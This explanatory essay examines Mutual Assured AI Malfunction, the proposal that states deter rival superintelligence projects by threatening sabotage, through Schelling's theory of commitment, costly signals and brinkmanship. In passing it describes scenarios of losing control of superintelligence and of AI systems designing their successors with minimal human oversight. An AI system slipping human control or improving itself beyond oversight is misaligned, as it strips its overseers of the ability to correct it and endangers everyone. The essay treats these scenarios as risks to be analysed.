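# Commitment and Risk in Threats to Sabotage Rival Superintelligence Projects

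## What is deterrence by threatened sabotage, and who has proposed it for AI?

Deterrence by threatened sabotage is a strategy in which a state tries to keep a rival from building a dangerous technology by threatening to wreck the project before it succeeds. In AI policy, the technology is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, and much of the debate over it is about whether governments would carry out the threat and whether their rivals would expect them to.

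### The vocabulary of threats

The terms come from coercion theory, the study of how states use threats to get their way. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the field its modern form in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains Schelling's categories to soldiers and officials.

Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making it expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat to make someone do something, or stop or undo something already under way. A deterrer punishes the target if it acts, while a compeller usually keeps punishing the target until it gives in. Biddle regards compellence as especially difficult, and cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that it succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. In both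 deterrence and compellence, the target makes the final decision. Schelling reserved the term "brute force" for cases where it does not, because the stronger party takes or destroys what it is after.

A deterrent threat can be to make an act fail (denial) or to inflict harm beyond that failure (punishment). NATO relied on both to deter the Soviet Union from seizing Western Europe. Because it had fewer ground forces than the Warsaw Pact, NATO relied heavily on American nuclear weapons even for denial. A red line is the act or threshold that should trigger a threatened response.

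Credibility is the degree to which the target believes that the threatener has both the capability and the will to carry out the threat. For example, when a householder puts up a sign advertising a burglar alarm, a burglar may doubt that there is an alarm (capability) or that anyone will bother to come when it rings (will).

The nuclear case Schelling discusses in *The Art of Commitment* was almost entirely about whether a country would be willing to carry out its threat. Nobody doubted that the United States would fight for California, but people in France doubted that it would fire missiles at Russia if Russia attacked France. The missiles were the same in both cases, but a president who fired them for France would invite the destruction of American cities on another country's behalf.

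### An earlier call for airstrikes

The idea of using force against AI projects is older than MAIM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could exterminate humanity, called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs in Time magazine in 2023. These runs are the computations that produce the most powerful AI systems. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

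Yudkowsky's threat was meant to enforce a ban that would bind everyone, and he didn't want anyone to frame it as a conflict between national interests. MAIM starts from that conflict and is meant to make use of it. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the MAIM paper on the forum LessWrong ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), thought the two ideas were fairly close when viewed broadly. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had offered no escalation ladder (an ordered list of responses from mild to severe) and had not explained how anyone would track the chips or detect a violation.

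### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed the company Scale AI at the time. They combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to build up national strength in AI and chips.

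Their case rests on a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger every state, including itself. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. Even a government that dismisses the risk of rogue AI can fear a superintelligence that an enemy controls.

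In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. Promises of restraint would not help much. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about fully automated AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. They also see a heightened risk of losing control from it, since human oversight would be minimal, so even the builder's allies would have grounds for alarm.

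Some scholars doubt that superintelligence would give its owner such power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from hunting down submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence. They also point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make a state quick to attack. At least at the start, MAIM depends on states having this fear, whether or not it is justified.

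Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition because, they argue, nobody has to set it up. The motive comes from the dilemma, and the means already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres whose size and heat make them hard to hide underground, lax security at most AI companies, and fragile supply chains for the best chips. Governments would not need to take a view on superintelligence before preparing, since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the alternatives less stable, because a state that bids for a monopoly invites attacks on its AI infrastructure, and either party to a moratorium could defect from it.

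The escalation ladder begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage and then overt cyberattacks. If these fail, leaders might consider "kinetic" (physical) attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state could turn to broader hostilities or threaten things its rival values that are unrelated to AI.

Most of this ladder is denial, because its purpose is to make the project fail, and punishment appears only near the top. The ladder also mixes deterrence with compellence, which the word "deterrence" tends to hide. A warning given before a rival begins fully automated AI research is deterrence in the strict sense. But the big AI programmes are already running, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to apply "escalating interventions" to a rival that continues. That is compellence, an attempt to make someone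 stop, which is harder than deterring them from starting. An attack that disables a project outright is brute force, because it works whatever the rival decides.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not present the default as safe, and much of its advice is about keeping it from escalating into war. It recommends that governments explain the ladder of escalation to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general conflict. It also recommends that they put data centres away from cities and agree on inspections and other means of verification, so that they can respond to what a rival is actually doing rather than what they imagine.

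MAIM needs each side's projects to stay vulnerable to attack, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways a rival could read as a drastic escalation, and the original MAIM paper puts security against terrorists ahead of security against superpowers. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security must therefore fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep AI capabilities from spreading to non-state groups but weak enough for other governments to see the project and sabotage it. They say this balance may hold while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

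Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see the appeal of MAIM as an alternative to an arms race, since it would slow both sides down. But they worry that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which they call dangerously unstable. A state that wanted to win would have a strong incentive to make its projects resistant in this way. One LessWrong reader's first thought was that such a state would put its cluster deep underground and cut it off from outside networks.

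### Prevention in place of retaliation

MAD and MAIM differ in when the response comes. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to sabotage a rival's project before the project is finished, because afterwards may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say that American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a better comparison. They ask critics to stop judging MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence. But Hendrycks and Schmidt blurred this distinction in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the week the paper came out, when they wrote that a destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation".

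One consequence of the change in timing is that a state practising prevention must judge from the outside how far a rival has got, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to miss. AI progress is hard to judge in this way. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing measures of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate.

Another objection concerns what the target stands to lose. An attacker under MAD loses its cities, while a state that races under MAIM may lose only its AI project, and it would lose much the same by giving up. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues raised this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to race. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and it might choose less alarming methods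 of research. If it ignored every warning, it would also reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but the paper's name for it implies more than that. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they do not expect any state to press on at all costs in practice, which is a prediction about how frightening the threat would be.

Identifying who was responsible also matters less for prevention than for retaliation, which requires a culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner never learns who carried it out. That seems right when the aim is to create a general risk of sabotage. It fits less well with their proposal to also use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, because the rival needs to be able to tell who is warning it.

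### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is a claim about both what states will do and what they should do. Both appear within a few lines in the Time article, whose authors expect MAIM to "become the default regime" and then say that for it to work the United States "must make clear" that it will respond to a rival's destabilising project. The LessWrong curator who promoted the post on the paper liked much of it but complained that the document kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable, as though trying to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

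Hendrycks and Khoja later distinguished MAIM's descriptive claim from its normative one more clearly. The descriptive claim is that states will be strongly inclined to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, whether or not anyone has heard of MAIM. The normative claim is that they should channel this impulse through escalation ladders, talks and verification. On this view, many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing to superintelligence, which would be dangerous with or without MAIM. This reply works only if the descriptive claim is true. If states would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, advising them to threaten attacks creates a new danger.

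Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not work. China and the United States, the two leaders in AI, also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. The science-fiction point is probably the weakest by now. The article quotes President Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though a leader can believe in an AI race without believing in superintelligence. The nuclear point is much stronger, but the article still does not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a state might do so again if it could plainly see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

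A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter passed on the writer Robert Wright's point that, on current projections, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American AI programmes. The reader wondered what to make of the apparent absence of sabotage. This absence is only weak evidence against the forecast, since successful covert sabotage would leave little for the public to see.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the forecast seriously but reject the advice. They treat "Threat of Sabotage" as one of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They think it would slow development without requiring much cooperation, but they rate its risk of war as high. They would prefer that governments build the means to halt dangerous AI work by agreement.

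Which reading is right also affects how much a government must do to make a threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project believable. Schelling observed that some threats are persuasive by nature, some have to be made persuasive, and some will always look like bluffs. If states are bound to attack a rival on the verge of superintelligence, the threat resembles the American threat to defend California and hardly needs stating. If they merely ought to attack, it is closer to the American promise to defend France, and a government has to do something to make others believe it. Schelling thought the government could give up its own freedom to back down, or create a danger that neither side fully controls. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely mostly on motive, means and clear communication.

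## Why would a state tie its own hands?

Having more options can be a handicap in a conflict, because a rival who knows that a government is free to back down may expect it to do so. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the "power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, then finding plenty of examples during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

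The essay's simplest case is a house sale. The seller knows that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay only $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 achieves little, since the seller expects the buyer to pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

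The bet is a commitment, a step taken in advance that removes discretion or penalizes backing down. To work, it has to be hard to reverse, visible to the other side, and in place before the other side moves. The seller might undo the bet by paying the third party a small sum to release the buyer, though that would be harder if the buyer had bet with many people. If the seller never heard about the bet, the buyer would have given up flexibility for nothing. If the seller had already made a similar bet against going below $19,000, there would be no sale.

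### A threat worked backwards

The buyer's commitment is unconditional, whereas a deterrent threat commits the threatener to a response that depends on what the rival does. A two-move game with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. The rival either acts or refrains, and if it acts, the threatener either responds or concedes.

| Outcome | Rival's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
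| Rival refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Rival acts, threatener concedes | +4 | −5 |
| Rival acts, threatener responds | −6 | −8 |

Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move. Once the rival has acted, the threatener loses 5 by conceding and 8 by responding, so it concedes. The rival can predict this before it moves. It expects +4 from acting and 0 from refraining, so it acts. Even if the threatener has announced that it would respond, the outcome is the same, because the announcement doesn't change the payoffs.

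If the threatener can no longer concede, the rival has to choose between −6 and 0, so it refrains. The threatener then gets 0 instead of −5 and never has to carry out the response, which is why a state might tie its own hands.

The threat works here even though the response would hurt the threatener more than the rival. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had thought a plausible threat must hurt the other side more. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, disagreed, because the rival only has to prefer complying to suffering the response. Someone in a new car can deter the driver of an old one by threatening a collision, provided the other driver believes the threat.

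The threatener must still be free to leave a compliant rival alone. If it were committed to attacking whatever the rival did, the rival would gain nothing by complying. Schelling also suggested the word "warning" for cases where the threatener would want to respond even without a commitment. If responding cost only 3 in this game, the threatener would prefer it to conceding and would need no commitment. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat preventive sabotage largely as a warning in this sense, since they expect states to prefer attacking a rival's project to living with its superintelligence.

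Commitment is also a gamble, because the rival may act anyway, by mistake or because it has misread the situation. The threatener then loses 8 instead of 5. With these numbers, committing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival acts anyway is below five in eight. The gamble looks much worse if the response could start a nuclear war, since the loss from a failed threat would be far greater.

### Five ways to give up the choice

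The most literal way for a state to tie its own hands is to burn the bridge its army would retreat across. An enemy that expects the army to retreat may keep advancing, but once the bridge is gone, it faces an opponent that can only fight. Schelling found the principle in Xenophon, the ancient Greek commander, who put his soldiers' backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to discourage an attack. When he had to charge a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape.

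In law, the party with the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident is the one who could still have stopped when the other no longer could. A successful commitment leaves that chance to the rival. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek did this in the 1950s by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island near the mainland, where evacuation under fire would have been very difficult. This committed Chiang to defending the island. It probably also committed the United States to helping, which shows that an ally can remove an option a government would have preferred to keep.

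An army that wants to hold its ground can commit itself to staying by burning the bridge behind it. Schelling wrote that to drive an enemy back, the army would have to set fire to the grass behind itself with the wind blowing towards the enemy, so that it had to advance. A state that wants a rival to shut down an AI programme can't just wait either, because the programme will continue unless the state acts.

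A tripwire is a force too small to win, placed where an attack on it would draw in a larger one. The classic case was the Western garrison in West Berlin, a city inside East Germany. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied troops, could do against the Soviet army. His answer was "they can die", in a way that meant the fighting could not stop there. American officials had reasoned similarly when they asked Congress to station divisions in Europe in peacetime, saying explicitly that the troops were there to leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that an attack would automatically involve the United States.

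The garrison met all three conditions. It was in plain view, it was there before any attack, and no president could have withdrawn it under pressure without humiliation. Schelling thought it made West Berlin one of the most impregnable military outposts of modern times. The Soviet Union never overran the city, which is consistent with his view, though the Soviets may have held back for other reasons.

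Sabotage has no obvious equivalent. Schelling retells a story in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, reminded that Berlin was not worth a war to him either, replied, "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". A state that attacks a data centre abroad also has to cross a frontier, at least electronically, while its rival can go on training its AI without confronting anyone's soldiers.

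More often, governments stake their reputations. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa (now Taiwan), and the United States signed an agreement with the Nationalist government there. Schelling saw this as a public ceremony, aimed mainly at China and the Soviet Union, that was meant to create an obligation as well as announce one. Afterwards the United States could not abandon the island without a severe loss of prestige. The gesture loses its value if a government makes it for every place it cares about.

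A government can stake its reputation on a threat only if an audience can see both the threat and whether the government carried it out, and if the reputation will matter in later dealings. Threats to sabotage AI projects may not meet these conditions. If the sabotage is covert, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the government attacked or backed down. And if a rival's superintelligence gave it permanent dominance, a reputation for keeping one's word might matter little afterwards. Schelling advised breaking a large threat into a series of smaller ones where possible, so that the threatener has a reason to carry out the first few as lessons. MAIM's escalation ladder could be used in this way.

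A government can also delegate the decision to someone with different incentives. In the game above, it might appoint an agent who would lose 2 by conceding and nothing by responding. The agent would respond, and a rival that knew this would refrain. Schelling analyzed a similar game in which a player irrevocably hands the last move to a third party. Even after paying for the third party's share of the outcome, the player ends up with 3 instead of 1.

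Insurance companies play this part in everyday life. A company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. In the early 1960s, some people proposed letting American field commanders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought part of the aim was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make the enemy think so. Delegation works only if the rival knows who holds the decision and what that person wants, and believes that the government can't take the decision back. Giving the decision to a machine would take the idea further.

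The last device is to cut communication. An envoy who carries a final offer and has no time to consult anyone cannot make concessions. Norway and Switzerland built something similar into their defence. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize if the country came under attack, whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Switzerland had told its soldiers in April 1940 to treat any order not to resist as enemy propaganda. Schelling believed these rules were mainly for discipline and morale but might also deter an invader. He added that such arrangements could be quite dangerous.

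The target of a threat can also make itself unable to comply, but it must do so before the threatener commits itself. Schelling illustrated this with Japanese railway workers who stopped trains in 1957 by sitting on the tracks. An engine driver could respond by setting the train to move slowly and visibly jumping off, so that only the strikers could prevent a disaster. The strikers could in turn lock themselves to the tracks and throw away the key, but they would have to convince the driver of this before the driver jumped.

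### Tied hands and sunk costs

These devices change what a government loses by backing down. A government can also try to prove its resolve by spending money now. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls the first approach tying hands and the second sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down. The main example is audience costs, the political damage that leaders suffer at home when they fail to carry out a threat. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever happens, for example by mobilizing troops.

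The difference matters in the earlier game, where the threatening government loses 5 if it concedes and 8 if it responds. A political penalty on conceding has to be larger than 3 to change its choice. With a penalty of 4, it would lose 9 by conceding, so it will respond. A penalty of 2 is too small and only adds to the government's losses, because it will still concede and lose 7 instead of 5. Schelling had made the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict* with penalties of limited size.

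Sunk costs work differently, because the government loses them whether it later responds or concedes. If it spends 2 on a show of force, it would still lose 3 less by conceding than by responding. The spending can help only by revealing how determined the government is. Suppose the rival is unsure whether it faces this government or a more determined one that would lose 12 by conceding and 8 by responding. Deterring the rival would save the first government 5 and the determined one 8. A show of force that cost 6 would be worthwhile only for the determined government, so the rival could take it as evidence of determination. If it cost only 3, both governments would spend the money, and the rival couldn't tell which one it faced.

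Fearon used a more general model, in which each state is unsure how much the other cares about the issue. He found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own plans, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to respond to a challenge. A weak government would like to scare off a rival by bluffing, but the rival knows this and ignores signals that are easy to send. Sunk costs large enough to persuade the rival are too large for a bluffer to accept. A government that ties its hands tightly enough has given itself a reason to fight, so it is no longer bluffing.

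Leaders also do better on average in the model by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. When a threat succeeds, a government that tied its hands loses nothing, whereas one that sank costs has already borne them. But if the rival goes ahead anyway, a government with tied hands will fight in some cases where it would otherwise have backed down. In a dispute between nuclear powers, the added risk of war might easily outweigh the advantage of avoiding sunk costs, so Fearon's result isn't a simple recommendation to make binding threats.

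The pressure can build up during a crisis. Fearon's earlier paper, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a public confrontation in which audience costs grow for as long as it lasts. This helps each leader learn how much the other cares, but it also makes retreat more damaging for both.

Real signals rarely fit into just one category. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilizing an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing is possible, so Fearon's result that leaders never bluff depends on keeping the two kinds of signal separate.

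*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. The signaller incurs the first kind later whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. It incurs the second kind now, but can offset it by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, these recoverable costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while the other three kinds helped only when they were high.

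Preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres would probably resemble Slantchev's mobilization, because it would cost money and make an attack more likely to succeed, and therefore more tempting. But these preparations would be much harder to display than an army on a border. The rival would have to see them for them to work as a signal, and if it saw them in detail, it could fix the weaknesses they were meant to exploit.

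### Why most commitments leave exits

A commitment does not have to be complete to deter. In the earlier game, the rival gains 4 if the threatener concedes and loses 6 if the threatener responds, so the rival should refrain once it thinks the chance of a response is above 40 percent. How firmly a government is committed depends on what it would lose by backing down and what the rival knows about that loss. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) presents a formal model of this, in which the ability to commit comes from the loss a side would suffer by conceding, and that loss depends on what each side has demanded.

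Governments rarely come close to committing themselves completely. Schelling remarked that nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. If the United States announced that it would go to war automatically, the Soviet Union would still expect it to reconsider and offer what Schelling's children called "one more chance". Rivals might believe a fanatic, but a government that wants to appear responsible can't easily act like one.

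President Kennedy came close to announcing automatic war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". This conflicted with his policy of keeping military responses proportionate to the provocation. Schelling thought the statement must still have raised the chance that a single nuclear explosion would lead to full-scale war. It partly committed the United States, even though nobody could be sure that Kennedy would follow through.

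Some of the ways a state can back out of a threat exist because nobody can define the threat in full detail. A few drunken soldiers who wander across a border have technically invaded, but no government will start a war over them. A rival can exploit this by starting with something too small to trigger a response and then slowly doing more. Schelling compared this to a child told to stay out of the water, who dips its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper each time, until the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. AI development also advances in many small steps, which gives a rival similar opportunities.

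States also look for ways out of a threat because it loses its purpose once it has failed. Carrying it out would then hurt both sides, so both have an interest in finding an excuse not to. A rival that can see the excuse in advance will take the threat less seriously. In Berlin, for example, the Western powers were firmly committed to their own part of the city but only vaguely to the city as a whole. When the Wall went up in 1961, they were able to decide that they had no obligation to knock it down. Schelling suspected that the Soviet leaders had expected this.

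At other times governments deliberately leave themselves free not to act. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether they judged it to be part of an assault on Formosa. This meant they did not have to fight over every shell that landed on a small island, but it also allowed China to test them.

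A government can also be committed without having said anything. Schelling described a commitment as "not so much a policy as a prediction" about what a government will do under pressure. The American secretary of state had described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea, and in May 1950 nobody could have confidently predicted that the United States would fight for it. Within weeks, American forces were at war there. A rival that looks only at formal promises can miss such a commitment, and the government itself may not realise it has one.

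A state usually suffers some harm when it uses a way out of a commitment. The Berlin Wall embarrassed the United States because many people had expected it to act, and officials only partly convinced them that it had never promised to. A commitment that a government could cancel just by saying so would be worthless.

Uncertainty can also help the threatener. If a government sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to, its rivals will be less keen to look for loopholes. Even in Berlin, where everyone knew which ground the garrison was defending, nobody had specified what would happen after an attack. Schelling considered it part of the threat that fighting over a few streets might spread in ways neither side intended.

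## How does a threat that leaves something to chance work?

A government that can't bring itself to carry out a disastrous threat may still be able to take a step that risks disaster. This was Schelling's second answer to the problem of unbelievable threats. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, and developed it in "The Manipulation of Risk", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Few people would believe a president who threatened to start a nuclear war over a small island. But the president could surround the island with warships, where a collision, a false alarm or a frightened officer might start a war that neither government wanted.

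This tactic is usually called brinkmanship. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) traces the word to a magazine interview in which Dulles talked about going "to the brink". The Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson then coined the term.

Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, with the two opponents roped together on it, rather than a sharp edge where someone can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Either can frighten the other by taking a few steps down, without ever meaning to jump, because either might slip. This would not work if the footing were firm and both had perfect balance.

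A threat that leaves something to chance works only if the uncertainty comes from something the government making it doesn't fully control. If the government says it may or may not retaliate, and keeps the choice for itself, it has admitted that it isn't committed.

### How much risk is enough?

Suppose a rival that acts faces a risk p of disaster. It loses L if the disaster happens and gains G if it doesn't. If it refrains, it gains and loses nothing. Acting brings it (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L), so the rival should refrain when the risk is above that level. If it would gain 10 or lose 90, a risk of more than 10 percent is enough to deter it.

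There is also a limit to the risk the threatener will run. Suppose it would lose S by conceding and D in a disaster. If it runs a risk p of disaster and the rival then quits, its expected loss is pD, which is smaller than S as long as p is below S/D. If it would lose 40 by conceding and 100 in a disaster, it should be willing to run a risk of up to 40 percent.

With these numbers, any risk between 10 and 40 percent works. At 20 percent, for example, the rival would lose 10 on average by acting, and the threatener would lose 20 on average by running the risk instead of 40 by conceding. A threat of certain disaster would be far more frightening, but the rival wouldn't believe it, because the threatener would have to lose 100 to avoid losing 40.

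The upper limit exists because the threatener shares the danger even when the threat succeeds. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver accelerates and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. They might crash before the hitchhiker complies, so the driver needs a speed that is dangerous but not too dangerous. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would have nothing to bargain with. A quick surrender helps both of them by shortening their exposure to the risk. With the numbers above, if the hitchhiker gave in soon enough to halve the driver's exposure, the threat would be worth making at a risk of up to 80 percent.

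Sometimes no level of risk works. A rival that expected to gain 90 instead of 10 would refrain only if the risk were above 50 percent, and this threatener won't go above 40. A state might gain that much from building superintelligence. Other states would also lose more by letting it succeed, so they would accept more risk. If the threatener would lose 80 by conceding, risks between 50 and 80 percent would work. But it would have to accept at least an even chance of disaster to avoid an outcome that is only somewhat less bad.

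### What if the rival holds out?

The two limits rest on expectations that can't both be right. The rival assumes it will keep its gain if both sides survive, while the threatener assumes the rival will quit. The risk each side will accept therefore depends on who it thinks will give way.

To include this doubt, suppose that after both sides have survived the risk, the rival quits only with probability q. Otherwise the threatener concedes and loses S after all. The threatener's expected loss from running the risk is now pD + (1 − p)(1 − q)S. This is less than S when p is below qS/(D − (1 − q)S). Keeping S at 40 and D at 100 gives these limits:

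| Chance that the rival quits (q) | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 0% | 0% |

If the rival will never quit, the threatener would run a risk of disaster and then concede anyway. Even if the rival might quit, only a risk above 10 percent deters it in this example, and a risk that large is worth running only if the threatener believes the rival has more than a one-in-six chance of quitting.

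A side's resolve is the greatest risk it would run rather than give way. If both sides knew that the rival would run at most a 10 percent risk and the threatener up to 40 percent, there would be no crisis, because the rival would expect the threatener to outlast it and wouldn't act. If both knew that the rival had more resolve, the threatener would concede at once. So both sides will run risks in a crisis only if at least one of them is unsure or mistaken about the other's resolve.

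This also means that the more resolute side can lose. A threatener willing to run a 40 percent risk might concede to a rival that would have quit at 10 percent, because it thought the rival was a fanatic. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate their resolve. Running a risk, like other costly signals, is more convincing than claiming to be willing to run it.

The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of this kind of contest. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) treats a crisis as a series of bargaining moves in which each state is uncertain of the other's resolve. A state learns about its opponent's resolve whenever the opponent carries on, because a less determined opponent would have been more likely to stop. But it can learn this only by staying in the crisis and running more risk.

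Military strength plays almost no role in the standard theory of brinkmanship, so a weak state can beat a strong one if it will tolerate more danger. Powell later pointed out that the theory largely assumed this. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he modelled a trade-off that leaders had apparently faced in real crises, in which using more force puts more pressure on an opponent but also makes escalation more likely. He found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side, probably because a determined defender will hold out anyway and the extra force mostly adds danger.

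*Threading the Needle* (2025) uses the same trade-off to argue that conventional forces can be more than tripwires in a nuclear crisis. A challenger can also coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with a limited military option that would achieve its purpose without escalating further than the challenger wants. MAIM's covert sabotage is closer to this than to brinkmanship, because it is supposed to stop a project even if nobody fears a wider war.

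### Where does the chance come from?

Schelling imagined a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. Once a day the wheel spins, and if it lands on the wrong number, the box starts a total war. Its owner shows the enemy how it works and explains that nobody can stop it until the enemy complies.

A lottery makes a threat smaller, but the government running it must still commit itself so that it cannot ignore the result. Suppose that the box's owner instead spun an ordinary wheel and had to start the war personally. If the wrong number came up, the owner would ignore the wheel, because starting the war would mean a loss of 100 and not starting it would mean a loss of 40.

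If a government can do this, a lottery has the large advantage that it runs only if the rival acts, so a successful threat creates no risk of disaster. By Schelling's formula for this case, if there were an even chance that the rival would ignore the threat, the threatener could accept up to a 67 percent chance of disaster in the lottery. The limit was 25 percent when the threatener had to run the risk before knowing whether the rival would quit.

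No government has a box like this, but most of the dangers in a crisis don't require such a commitment, because no one decides to bring them about. Schelling gave the example of two people in a boat. The threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is hard to believe, but someone who starts rocking the boat has already put both people in danger of drowning. The purest real example he could think of was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft by flying dangerously close to it.

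Some of the risk comes from false alarms and broken equipment, and some from the way governments make decisions. What a government does in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies its staff have finished, and what an official with delegated authority decides alone. Officials also can't plan for everything, partly because they have to keep secrets from one another.

Schelling thought any limited war was frightening, as a fight over Berlin would be, because it might spread. Western forces in Europe could therefore help deter an attack even if they expected to lose the local battle. He compared them to a series of tripwires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the danger would grow as the Soviet army crossed one after another. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. A threat of this kind also does less harm when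 it fails. If a rival ignores a one-in-twenty risk of all-out war, there is still a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

As in Russian roulette, surviving one round doesn't show that the next will be safe. Schelling gave the example of imposing a 1 percent risk of disaster for every week that an enemy failed to comply. The accumulated risk would pass 10 percent in the eleventh week and 40 percent in the fifty-first. But a government deciding whether to hold out for another week would still face a risk of 1 percent for that week. Unless it had learned something new about its opponent, it would have no more reason to give in than it had at the beginning. A steady risk can therefore continue without persuading the government to comply, which puts pressure on the threatener to increase it.

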